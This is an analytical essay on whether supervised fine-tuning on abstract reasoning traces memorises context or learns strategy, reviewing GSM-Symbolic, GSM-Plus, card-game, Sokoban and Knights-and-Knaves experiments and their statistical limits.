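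Models fine-tuned on abstract traces do worse on the original GSM-Plus problems than the same models do when prompted. The 7B model solves 91.8% of them when prompted and 82.3% after SFT. It must already have had a strategy for choosing the right operations in most of these problems before the fine-tuning. Part of its prompted accuracy may come from familiarity, since Gao and colleagues note in their slides that this model's earlier training included fine-tuning on GSM8K. Even so, the fine-tuned model seems to apply its strategy less reliably in an unfamiliar notation, rather than to have failed to acquire one.

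In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) report a similar problem with prompting. When they asked Llama-3-8B to lay out its solutions in ways that differed from the usual examples, its accuracy fell sharply and many of its answers were empty. They compare this to dual-task interference in psychology, where people perform worse because they are doing two things at once. Fine-tuning should reduce this interference by giving the model many examples of the new layout, but two passes through 6,386 traces may not remove it.

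### A lower level and a larger drop

A method can score low on altered problems because it scores low on all problems or because its score drops when the problems change. Only a larger drop points specifically to the alteration. The next table separates the two by showing how many percentage points SFT alone scores below the full method.

| | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, original 100 problems | 8.0 | 9.0 |
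| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| GSM-Plus, original 1,319 problems | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| GSM-Plus, numbers changed | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| GSM-Plus, question rephrased | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| GSM-Plus, distractor added | 8.3 | 7.8 |

Most of the gap between SFT-only training and the full method is already present on the original problems. New names and numbers widen it by 7 points for the 0.5B model and by less than 3 for the 7B model, and rephrasing widens it by 3 for both, as the claim about new contexts predicts. Distractors widen the gap by only 1 point for the 7B model, though they ought to be a severe test of a model that relies on surface context. They narrow it for the 0.5B model, which loses about 7 points with SFT only and 10 with the full method.

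Gao and colleagues measure the drop on GSM-Symbolic as a share of the original accuracy. By this measure, the 7B model loses 4.2% after SFT alone and 7.7% with prompting, so the fine-tuned version is more stable. The 0.5B model shows the opposite pattern, losing 17.9% after SFT and 10.6% with prompting.

Gao and colleagues' results for chain-of-abstraction training, the earlier method that uses plain SFT and symbols only for calculated results, help to resolve the question. They trained nine models this way on the same source problems. All nine scored lower on the original 100 problems than with prompting, but they also lost a smaller share of their accuracy when names and numbers changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 72.0% to 69.4% with this training and from 87.0% to 82.4% with prompting.

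A small drop doesn't necessarily show understanding, because a model that solves only the easiest problems may solve them whatever the names are, and have few borderline successes to lose. The comparison with prompting also mixes strategy with arithmetic. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of GSM-Symbolic, divides a word problem into translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and counts only the translation as reasoning. It cites a template whose original problem had 62 toys, while the variants have between 100 and 500. Using a model of how accuracy falls with the number of digits, it estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original.

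Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic as a whole tend to be larger than those in the original problems. Under the standard prompt, accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount for 8 of 20 models, but for four of those eight the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote a Python function and a computer ran it, larger numbers no longer predicted more errors. A SymPy solver protects abstractly trained models from these errors in much the same way.

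Arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. Mathstral-7B, one of the nine models that Gao and colleagues trained, was among the eight with a significant change, and the size of the numbers did not explain that change. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the model was reproducing patterns from its training data. The drop under Gao and colleagues' full method also stays small when the models do their own arithmetic, at 0.9% for the 0.5B model and 1.1% for the 7B model. Gao and colleagues did not repeat that test on the SFT-only models, so it is unclear how much of the difference between SFT and prompting comes from the solver.

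Low accuracy on the original test problems is still compatible with the claim of Gao and colleagues. Unless those problems leaked into a model's earlier training, they are new to it too, so accuracy on them should already suffer if SFT ties operations to details of the training stories. Too little training or trouble with the notation could equally explain low accuracy. To tell these explanations apart, one could compare accuracy on the training problems with accuracy on the original test problems. A model that had tied its strategy to the training stories would do well on the training problems and badly on the test problems, while one that had not mastered the notation would do badly on both.

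### How much 100 problems can show

The original side of GSM-Symbolic consists of one set of 100 problems, so a single problem is worth a whole percentage point. If a model has probability p of solving each of N problems, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The SFT-only 0.5B model scored 36% on 100 problems, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 27% to 46%, which includes both the model's score on the varied problems (29.6%) and the full method's score on the original ones (44.0%). For the 7B model, which scored 82.0%, the interval runs from about 73% to 88%. This includes its score on the varied problems (78.5%) but not the full method's 91.0%.

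These intervals somewhat overstate the noise in a drop, because the original and varied problems share the same 100 templates, and a hard template lowers both scores. The spread between the 50 varied sets is a better guide. With the other methods, scores on these sets had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3.3 points for the 0.5B model and 1.6 to 3.3 points for the 7B model. Gao and colleagues give no such figure for SFT alone. If SFT's spread was similar, the 0.5B model's drop of 6.4 points is roughly two to two and a half standard deviations, which suggests a real decline. The 7B model's drop of 3.5 points is roughly one to two standard deviations and could easily be chance.

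The same caution applies to the benchmark's original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that performance fell for all the models they tested. In a reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts that tested each of the 25 models separately, 21 showed no significant difference between original and varied problems, three did significantly worse on the varied ones and one did significantly better. A test on a single set of 100 problems can easily miss a real drop, so a nonsignificant result does not mean there was none. Taken together, the models did show some evidence of a decline. The evidence was much clearer for irrelevant information, which made all the models do significantly worse.

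GSM-Plus is more informative here because it has 1,319 problems in each set. The standard error of each SFT-only score is between 1.0 and 1.4 points. On the original problems, SFT alone scores 11.0 and 6.9 points below the full method. Each gap is at least about five times the standard error of the difference, so the gaps are real. The drops on distractors are also real, but the drops of 3.4 and 2.3 points on rephrased questions are less certain.

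An oddity in the GSM-Plus results suggests a further source of error. Changing only the numbers in a problem should not change the models' answers, because the abstract question stays the same and the models always choose the most probable next token. The full method's results are almost exactly as expected, with the 0.5B model scoring 46.70% on the original problems, on those with more digits and on those with substituted numbers. But after SFT alone, the same model scores 35.7% on the original problems and 38.0% when the numbers change. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference, and greater robustness cannot account for a gain on identical abstract questions.

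The conversion into symbols may be responsible. In the published egg example, the larger model changed "on some trays" to "on the tray", despite instructions to leave all other words alone. Whatever the cause, one score moved by more than 2 points without any intended change in the text, and the drop on rephrased questions is not much bigger.

### Removing the story from the answer

Gao and colleagues trained some models to write only the formulas, using SFT followed by the same RL as in the full method. On problems with new names and numbers, the 0.5B model reached 23.1% accuracy and the 7B model reached 69.3%. The models that wrote out the story scored higher without any RL, at 29.6% and 78.5%.

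The bare formulas did not make the small model more stable either. Its score fell from 30.0% on the original problems to 23.1% on the varied ones, a slightly larger drop in points than after SFT with the story. The 7B model lost only 1.7 points, but from a much lower level. On distractors, the small model scored 16.5% and the 7B model 55.1%, both far worse than their SFT-only counterparts.

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results to pretraining, in which models seldom see a bare chain of symbols. The missing sentences would also have helped the model solve the problem. When a model writes that Natalia sold [in0] clips in April and [out0] in May, it picks out the quantities for the next formula and notes what they mean. Without the sentences, it has to do both while writing the formula.

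So writing the story is useful for a model, but including it in the loss may not be. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it removed the story from the answer entirely. A fairer test would keep the story in the answer but exclude its tokens from the loss.

### Removing the layout

Gao and colleagues also used SFT and RL to train models on abstract traces in the plainer Socratic layout. These traces keep a sub-question before each formula, but have no list at the start and do not restate the conditions. On problems with new names and numbers, the models scored 42.6% and 88.1%, only about 2 points below the full method.

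Distractors had a much larger effect. On problems with distractors, the 0.5B model scored 23.6% and the 7B model 66.8%, which was 19 and 22 points below their scores on the original problems. With the full method, the scores were 36.5% and 82.3%.

An example from GSM-Plus shows how the layout can help. Of 240 people in a race, 80 are Japanese and the rest Chinese, and the Chinese team has 60 boys. The question is how many girls the Chinese team has. The distractor is that the Japanese group has 30 girls and 50 boys. With ordinary prompting, the 7B model added the 50 Japanese boys to the 60 Chinese boys, subtracted the total from the 160 Chinese participants and answered 50. After the full method, it added up the Japanese boys and girls under a separate sub-question but never used the result. In its last formula, it subtracted only the 60 Chinese boys from 160 and got the correct answer, 100.

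SFT alone with the GranulAR layout scored higher on problems with distractors than SFT and RL with the plainer layout (28.3% against 23.6% for the 0.5B model, and 74.5% against 66.8% for the 7B model), even though it scored lower on the original problems. The next-token loss, applied to every word of the trace, was enough to teach a habit that carried over to altered problems and helped there.

Saying that a model learned "only the format" is therefore a milder criticism than it sounds. A model could replace the angle brackets and symbol names with other notation without reasoning any differently. But the format also includes the list of sub-questions and the restated conditions, and writing those involves planning the solution and selecting the quantities. A model that learns to fill them in sensibly has learned part of a strategy. A model can also follow the layout perfectly but fill them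 in badly, which leads to a wrong answer.

### Counting the errors

Gao and colleagues publish one such answer, from the 7B model after the full method. In the problem, Bill starts on the 3rd floor and takes the lift up to the floor equal to 4 times his starting floor plus 6, which is floor 18. The model's first sub-question was how many floors Bill goes *up*. It calculated in0 × in1 + in2 = out0, which is 18, and then added the starting floor to get 21. All its formulas are readable and solvable, and they fit the sub-questions. The mistake was in the plan, which the model wrote in ordinary words before any formula.

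This example comes from the only error analysis in the paper. Gao and colleagues examined the 35 GSM8K test problems that the 7B model solved with prompting but not after the full method, and attributed every failure to a minor misunderstanding. They suggest that breaking a problem into sub-questions sometimes leads the model to overthink it.

The published accuracies correspond to 1,211 problems solved with prompting and 1,176 after the full method, a difference of 35. If the count of 35 covers every problem that the model solved with prompting but missed after the full method, then the model solved none of the 108 unaltered problems it had missed before. The full method's benefit for this model would then lie entirely in keeping its performance steady when the problems change. But the count may simply be the difference between the two totals.

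The analysis leaves out the SFT-only models, which the claim depends on. The appendices contain no direct measure of memorisation for these models, such as their accuracy on the training problems or the similarity of their answers to the training traces. They also give no count of format errors. Gao and colleagues infer from accuracy alone that SFT teaches a decent format but often fails to teach the strategy.

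Accuracy sets a lower limit on how often a model gets the format right, because an answer must be readable and solvable to count as correct. The SFT-only 7B model solved 82.3% of the original GSM-Plus problems, so it got the format right in at least that many cases. For the 0.5B model, the limit is only 35.7%. The other 64.3% of its answers could be well-formed but use the wrong operations, as the claim requires, or they could have format errors such as missing brackets and undefined symbols.

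The improvement after RL does not show whether the small model had failed to learn the format or the strategy from SFT. If the script cannot extract a formula from an answer, that answer earns no reward, so RL trains the format along with the strategy. If many of the model's failures after SFT were notation errors, RL could have raised its score considerably just by correcting them.

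## Memorised contexts and ignored instructions

Gao and colleagues did not measure memorisation directly, but other groups have tried to, mostly with puzzles whose rules they could change. These groups use "memorisation" for at least three kinds of behaviour, which need different tests.

### Recall, incidental details and constant instructions

A model recalls a training sample if it reproduces the text or the answer it saw in training. It relies on an incidental detail if its steps depend on something in the story that is not the reason for the answer, such as a phrase or a name. It ignores a constant instruction if part of the prompt stayed the same throughout training and the model answers as if that part were still the same after it changes.

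| Behaviour | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a sample | Edit a known problem slightly so that its answer changes. | The model gives the old answer. |
| Relying on an incidental detail | Change the details and keep the structure, or keep the details and change the structure. | The steps follow the details, not the structure. |
| Ignoring a constant instruction | Change the instruction, then score the answers by both the new and the old one. | The answers are wrong by the new instruction and right by the old one. |

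Suppose a test changes "older" to "younger" in the training problem about Li and Jung. A model that has memorised the sample still writes in0 + in1, which is now wrong. A model that adds whenever it sees "older than" may well subtract here and pass, but it fails on the question about Zhou, where "older than" calls for subtraction. Neither test shows whether the model follows its instructions. One could test that by training it on prompts that always ask for angle brackets around the formulas, then asking for square brackets.

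*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same logic to detect recall. When a small edit changes a problem's meaning, a model that recalls the answer should repeat it, while a model that reasons should adapt. The paper adds that a paraphrase may disrupt a model that has memorised the problem but not one that reasons. This test is less specific, because a model that relies on the problem's wording can fail on a paraphrase without having stored any answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven leading models of the time often reproduced the reasoning for a familiar puzzle when given a slightly altered version.

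Recall seems to be partly separable from reasoning inside a model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit to a model's weights after which the model kept only 3–16% of its original accuracy on memorised sequences, but 95–106% on logical reasoning and 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy mathematics.

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on incidental details. They asked models whether Pythagoras' theorem applied to a triangle, and varied one angle. The right answer is yes only at 90 degrees. When they added the words "right angle" to the question without making the angle 90 degrees, the models leaned towards yes. In a second test, about tangents to a circle, models already over-relied on keywords before any fine-tuning, and SFT on ordinary problems and solutions made this worse. The same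 kind of SFT lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 56.3% to 39.0% on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, but raised that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 40.6% to 44.4% on harder mathematics problems.

Rewording an instruction is a poor way to test whether a model ignores it. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction throughout, then measured how much performance varied when the instruction was reworded. SFT reduced this variation by about 54–71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and made no clear difference at 8 billion. The reduction could mean that the models became more robust to wording, or that they ignored the instruction, since a model that ignored it would also perform about equally well under every wording. Only an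 instruction with a different meaning can distinguish between these explanations.

### New rules for a card game and a walk

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made that kind of change in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images.

In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must make 24 using each card's value exactly once. The prompt states what the jack, queen and king are worth. In training they all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, the old rule allows 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24. Under the new rule, that sum gives 27, but (13 − 5) × (6 − 3) works.

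In V-IRL, the model follows directions along real streets in New York. During training, it named its turns by compass direction, such as "east". The test prompt allowed only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues started every run from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT, then continued with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the new rules.

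| | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues plot the results under the training rules as curves, without exact figures. SFT generally did well under these rules, except in the card game with images, where it fell short of RL and did not clearly exceed 30% at any learning rate they tried. Lin and colleagues replicated the text version of the card game with other models, and SFT solved 61% and 71% of the problems under the training rule.

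RL's advantage under the new rules is consistent, but in the card game it is small and depends on retries. The model could attempt each card problem several times, with feedback after each attempt, and needed to succeed only once. RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round. In the image version of V-IRL, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rules.

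The most striking result, the drop from 80.8% to 1.3%, is weak evidence about whether the model can still navigate. A typical instruction reads "turn left to face east". In training, the correct action for a turn was always the compass direction, so a model could handle every turn by copying the word after "face". In one failure that Chu and colleagues print, the instruction was to turn right to face northwest. The model picked out the correct sentence and answered "northwest", which was no longer an allowed action. The published routes begin with a turn, and an episode ends once the model has used up its attempts. A model that kept the old names would therefore usually fail at the first step, before reaching the "forward" moves, whose name had not changed.

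Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their experiments do not measure that. The model answered "northwest" on a route that had its own directions, so it applied an old rule to a new case rather than repeating a training example.

The card game also changes two things at once, because the new rule introduces numbers above 10 that the model never had to calculate with in training. In the published text examples of the prompt, the task description gives the new values, but the output format description still says that jack, queen and king count as 10. If the models saw the prompt in that form, a model that used the old values was following part of the prompt.

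Ignored instructions cannot explain all of the paper's results. In another test the rules stayed the same and only the images changed, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities. SFT lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 13.7% on the card task and from 16.7% to 11.1% on the street task, while RL raised it to 41.2% and 77.8%. Chu and colleagues found that more SFT made the model worse at recognising the cards. They suggest that the model may overfit to the answer's reasoning tokens and neglect the tokens that identify the cards, because the reasoning tokens are more frequent. The argument about abstract traces is similar, except that there the model neglects the reasoning in favour of the description.

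### The fake environment

Lin and colleagues asked what an SFT model does when it fails under a new instruction. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions from six-by-six grids with one box, each position paired with the correct move (Up, Down, Left or Right).

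In three tests, the prompt gave the moves new names: the digits 1 to 4 in one, the letters A to D in another, and the arbitrary symbols *, &, 1 and M in the third. After training on answers without reasoning, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with any of the new ones.

A score of zero could mean that the unfamiliar prompt confused the model so badly that it played at random, that the model wrote something other than a move, or that it played as well as ever but still called its moves Up and Down. The fake environment distinguishes between these explanations. Its prompt tells the model to answer with digits, but the program that runs the puzzle accepts only the original words, so a model that followed the prompt would score zero. Qwen solved 93% of puzzles there, and Llama 90%. Since a solution takes a series of correct moves, the models must have kept nearly all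 their skill and ignored the new names.

Lin and colleagues also tracked whether each answer was valid. In Sokoban, an answer is valid if it uses one of the allowed names, even if the move is bad. In the card game, it must apply the stated card values and form a legal equation, which need not come to 24. A valid but wrong answer means the model followed the instruction but could not solve the problem. An invalid answer means the model did not follow the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so the fake environment is needed alongside this measure.

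Validity was high at the start of SFT and then fell rapidly. The models could follow the instruction before fine-tuning but stopped doing so as training went on. The loss did not prevent this, because when an instruction never changes, a model can ignore it without making any errors in training. Lin and colleagues explain the failure with their frozen-prompt hypothesis, which is that SFT trains a model to predict the answer from the parts of the input that vary and to treat the fixed parts as irrelevant.

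RL under a single rule does not directly reward the model for reading other instructions either, so something else must explain its better results. Perhaps RL changes the original model less than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Varied instructions and reasoning traces

If the constant instruction is the cause, varying it should remove the failure. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example, stated in the prompt what each word meant, and kept the same loss. In separate runs, they added reasoning traces, with or without the varied names. The table gives success rates on Sokoban, or the lowest and highest rates where there were three tests. The harder puzzles had a larger grid, two boxes or both.

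| Model and training | Original names | New names | Fake environment | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.19–0.64 |
| Qwen, answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0 | 0.09–0.53 |
| Qwen, reasoning traces | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.03 | 0.28–0.57 |
| Qwen, traces, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0 | 0.40–0.74 |
| Qwen, RL | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0 | 0.10–0.36 |
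| Llama, answers only | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08–0.53 |
| Llama, answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0 | 0.12–0.47 |
| Llama, reasoning traces | 0.99 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24–0.60 |
| Llama, traces, varied names | 0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0 | 0.30–0.67 |
| Llama, RL | 0.43 | 0.10–0.28 | 0 | 0.02–0.18 |

With varied names, success under new names rose from zero to at least 0.84, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because changing the suspected cause moved both scores in the predicted direction. Varied names did not help with harder puzzles, where Qwen mostly did slightly worse.

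Reasoning traces helped there, especially with two boxes, and weakened the shortcut even when the names did not vary. Writing out the reasoning may lead the model to restate what each symbol means before it chooses a move. The traces did not fully remove the shortcut, particularly for Llama, which still solved 32% of puzzles in the fake environment.

The card game results are similar, with one exception. After training on answers alone, Llama solved 71% of problems with the original values, none when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68% in the fake environment. The new values are within the range of the training numbers, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. Qwen scored 61% with the original values, 23% and 25% with the new ones, and only 1% in the fake environment. Its accuracy clearly fell, but it was not simply playing by the old rule. Training on varied values still raised its scores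 to 71% and 70%.

When face cards were worth 12, however, Qwen solved 9% of the problems after training on varied values without reasoning, compared with 85% after training on reasoning traces with the original values. Chu and colleagues' test required both following an instruction and calculating with unfamiliar numbers, which are separate skills.

To check whether the training data were to blame, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples that contained failed attempts and feedback. They saw the same decline under the new rule and concluded that memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training". But the failed attempts added variety to the play without changing the rule. When Lin and colleagues varied the rule and kept the same training objective, the failure largely disappeared.

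They tested only two tasks and two models, and for each method they reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test tasks, which inflates every score. The RL run for Llama is a weak baseline because it reached only 0.43 on the original Sokoban task. The reasoning traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RL on each task. The comparison therefore shows that a model can acquire these skills through SFT on good traces, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary for producing those traces.

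Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original by penalising changes to its weights. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of Sokoban puzzles with new names and none in the fake environment, but its score with the original names fell to 77%. A second penalty, on changes to the output probabilities, is harder to assess because two of its three rows of Sokoban results are identical for Qwen and Llama, which is probably a copying error.

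Two other papers dispute the slogan on different grounds. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* attributes SFT's poor generalization to the amount of SFT data, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* attributes it to stopping training too early.

### A different failure from the one in abstract traces

The SFT models in these experiments, like those Gao and colleagues discuss, fail when something in the prompt changes, but the failures are close to opposites. The experiments therefore don't confirm what Gao and colleagues say about abstract traces.

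In Sokoban, the instruction was the same in every training example, and the model learned to ignore it when it should have used it. In the abstract traces, the context was different in nearly every example, such as a story about clips in one and ages in another. Gao and colleagues say that the model learned these contexts too well, so that new ones, which it should ignore, skew its formulas.

Renaming the moves changes the correct answer, so a model fails that test if its answer stays the same. A model fails the test that renames Li and Jung if its formula changes, because the correct formula is still the same. A model that ignored names would do badly on the first test and perfectly on the second. GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus vary the problems but keep the abstract task and its notation the same as in training, so a frozen prompt can hardly explain the errors that Gao and colleagues found.

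The remedy also does not apply directly. Lin and colleagues varied a constant part of the prompt, but the stories in the abstract traces already vary. The traces may instead lack counterexamples to cues such as "older than". In Sokoban, the missing examples were easy to identify and generate because a single line of the prompt had never changed. For thousands of word problems, nobody has a list of the cues that happen to appear with a particular operation.

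The experiments weaken a general form of the claim, that next-token loss alone forces a model to keep to its training context. The same loss produced one model that ignored the instruction and another that followed it, depending on the training data. This has not yet been tested for story details in abstract traces.

### Memorising and reasoning at the same time

Premise 3 is that fitting the training contexts hinders the learning of a general strategy. An earlier study, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), measured both the fitting and the learning using Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent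 solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. If Zoey instead says "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight", both are knaves. A program can generate such puzzles, alter one statement and compute the new answer.

Their memorisation score, LiMem, combines accuracy on a set of puzzles with consistency under small changes:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after one statement changes, its score is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5. A high score suggests memorisation, but a low score suggests reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

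Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, either with reasoning steps or with answers alone. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 50%. Scores were higher when the logic of a puzzle was changed than when its wording was changed, so the models coped better with rephrased puzzles than with logically different ones.

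The highest scores, about 80% for Llama3-8B, came from swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy on the swapped puzzles was close to zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. Another possible reason, under the frozen-prompt hypothesis, is that the definition of a knight never changed during training. A fake environment that scored answers by the old definition could have shown whether the models were still solving the puzzles by that definition.

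The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen, even as their memorisation score rose. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Random guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this kind, so the model cannot have achieved this by recalling stored answers.

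Two further experiments support the same conclusion. A simple classifier using activations from partway through the layers of the fine-tuned Llama3-8B could tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones with near-perfect accuracy. This was much harder with the original model's activations. Llama3-8B also improved when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, presumably because it could learn from the identities that were right. But on five-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini improved only when at most half of the training answers were wrong.

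The LiMem score, which is meant to measure memorisation, can rise even while a model gets better at solving changed puzzles. During Llama3-8B's training, LiMem rose, but the share of solved training puzzles that the model failed after a small change fell. Suppose that a model first solves 40% of the training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change, which gives a score of 0.32. Later it solves all of them and fails half after a change, which gives 0.5. The score has risen, but so has the share of changed puzzles that the model solves, from 8% to 50%.

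In *Logic-RL*, a follow-up by a different group, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles. In one run they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, keeping the shortest for each puzzle. The memorisation score rose rapidly, but accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. Training with RL instead improved accuracy far more, with little or no rise in the score. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the format of the answers. The small gain on new puzzles is better evidence for this than the rising score. Choosing the shortest answers may also have removed some of the reasoning the model needed to learn.

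The conference version by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) adds Zebra puzzles, another kind of logic puzzle, and again finds that memorisation and reasoning grow together. Premise 3 therefore does not hold as a general rule about SFT, because fitting the training samples closely does not always hinder a general strategy. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues suggest how memorisation and reasoning can coexist. They trained models on four-digit addition and two-step relational problems in which some of the labels were wrong. The models memorised the wrong labels but still computed the correct intermediate results while retrieving those labels.

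## Abstraction shown in the prompt and abstraction learned in training

Premise 5 is that instructions and examples in a prompt are not enough to make a model reason abstractly, so it needs training. Gao and colleagues write that "LLMs are poor at following in-context demonstrations to reason in abstract manner". If a model can in fact reason with symbols when a prompt shows it how, the failure of SFT should be interpreted differently, because the model already has the strategy and fine-tuning can only make it more or less reliable.

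### Where the premise comes from

*AbstRaL* cites the earlier chain-of-abstraction work for this premise. The relevant evidence there is one small comparison, which Gao and colleagues first posted in January 2024. They gave Llama-2-Chat-7B GSM8K problems with a few solved examples in the prompt. The model solved 24.0% of the problems when the examples were in ordinary prose, 20.6% when they were Python programs (PAL), and 9.9% when they were declarative programs (DECLARATIVE). After fine-tuning on abstract chains, it solved 38.3%.

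The comparison does not test the premise, because none of the prompts contained an abstract chain. PAL and DECLARATIVE need a model that can write code, and Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of a dedicated coding model. The fine-tuned model also had thousands of training problems, while the prompted model had a handful. When they fine-tuned the same model on ordinary traces, it solved 35.4%, so 11 of the 14 points between 24.0% and 38.3% came from fine-tuning itself rather than from abstraction.

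A direct test would be to put several abstract chains in the prompt, ask the model for another, and pass the new chain's formulas to the same equation solver. Neither paper reports such a test.

### Prompting newer models

Llama-2-Chat-7B dates from 2023, and later models do much better with programs. In *AbstRaL*, Gao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with eight examples of solutions, written in either Python or prose. On GSM-Symbolic problems with new names and numbers, the model solved 86.7% with the Python examples and 87.7% with the prose examples. Its accuracy fell less from the original problems with Python (4.8%) than with prose (7.7%).

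The program prompt even did better than fine-tuning on abstract traces without RL, which left the same model at 78.5% on those problems. The comparison is fairly even, since a computer does the arithmetic in both cases. The prompted programs also scored higher on all the GSM-Plus sets, though by less than a point on those with changed numbers or distractors.

The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is closer to what the premise predicts. The model solved 27.0% of the varied problems with program examples, compared with 34.0% with prose examples and 29.6% after SFT on abstract traces. The premise may therefore describe small models better than large ones.

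A program is not quite an abstract chain, because it can calculate directly with numbers, as in "12 + 2", instead of with named quantities. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and scored writing the right expression for a problem separately from calculating its value. When the models had to answer without writing any steps, arithmetic limited accuracy more than the choice of expression did. Writing out the steps helped mainly with the calculation. These models could often set up a problem correctly without any training on abstract traces.

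The training data for both methods also came from prompted models. In the 2024 work, Gao and colleagues showed LLaMa-70B five examples of solutions rewritten as abstract chains. Its rewritings of 5,579 of the 7,473 GSM8K training solutions (about 75%) passed the solver's check. For *AbstRaL*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also had to replace the numbers in the question, a harder task, and 87% of its rewritings passed the first check. Gao and colleagues later used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the rewriting, and training on its traces gave roughly the same final scores.

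The rewriting shows that a model can learn the notation, and thus the format, from a few examples in the prompt. Rewriting is easier than solving, however, because the worked solution already shows which quantities to combine. The evidence on strategy comes instead from the program prompts and from Cheng and colleagues' separate scores.

### Fine-tuning on abstract chains that did transfer

The chain-of-abstraction experiments used plain SFT with the next-token loss, and the models did better on problem collections they had not trained on. Gao and colleagues trained on GSM8K and on 677 single-step problems from ASDiv, another collection of word problems, then tested on SVAMP (1,000 problems) and MAWPS (2,065 problems). The table gives the percentages that Llama-2-Chat-7B solved. The last two rows show results from training without the single-step problems.

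| | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 24.0 | 51.3 | 76.3 |
| SFT on ordinary traces | 35.4 | 46.9 | 73.4 |
| SFT on abstract chains, with solver | 38.3 | 54.2 | 82.1 |
| SFT on abstract chains, without solver | 35.0 | 51.5 | 77.4 |
| SFT on ordinary traces, GSM8K only | 36.2 | 35.3 | 59.6 |
| SFT on abstract chains, with solver, GSM8K only | 39.7 | 44.4 | 73.3 |

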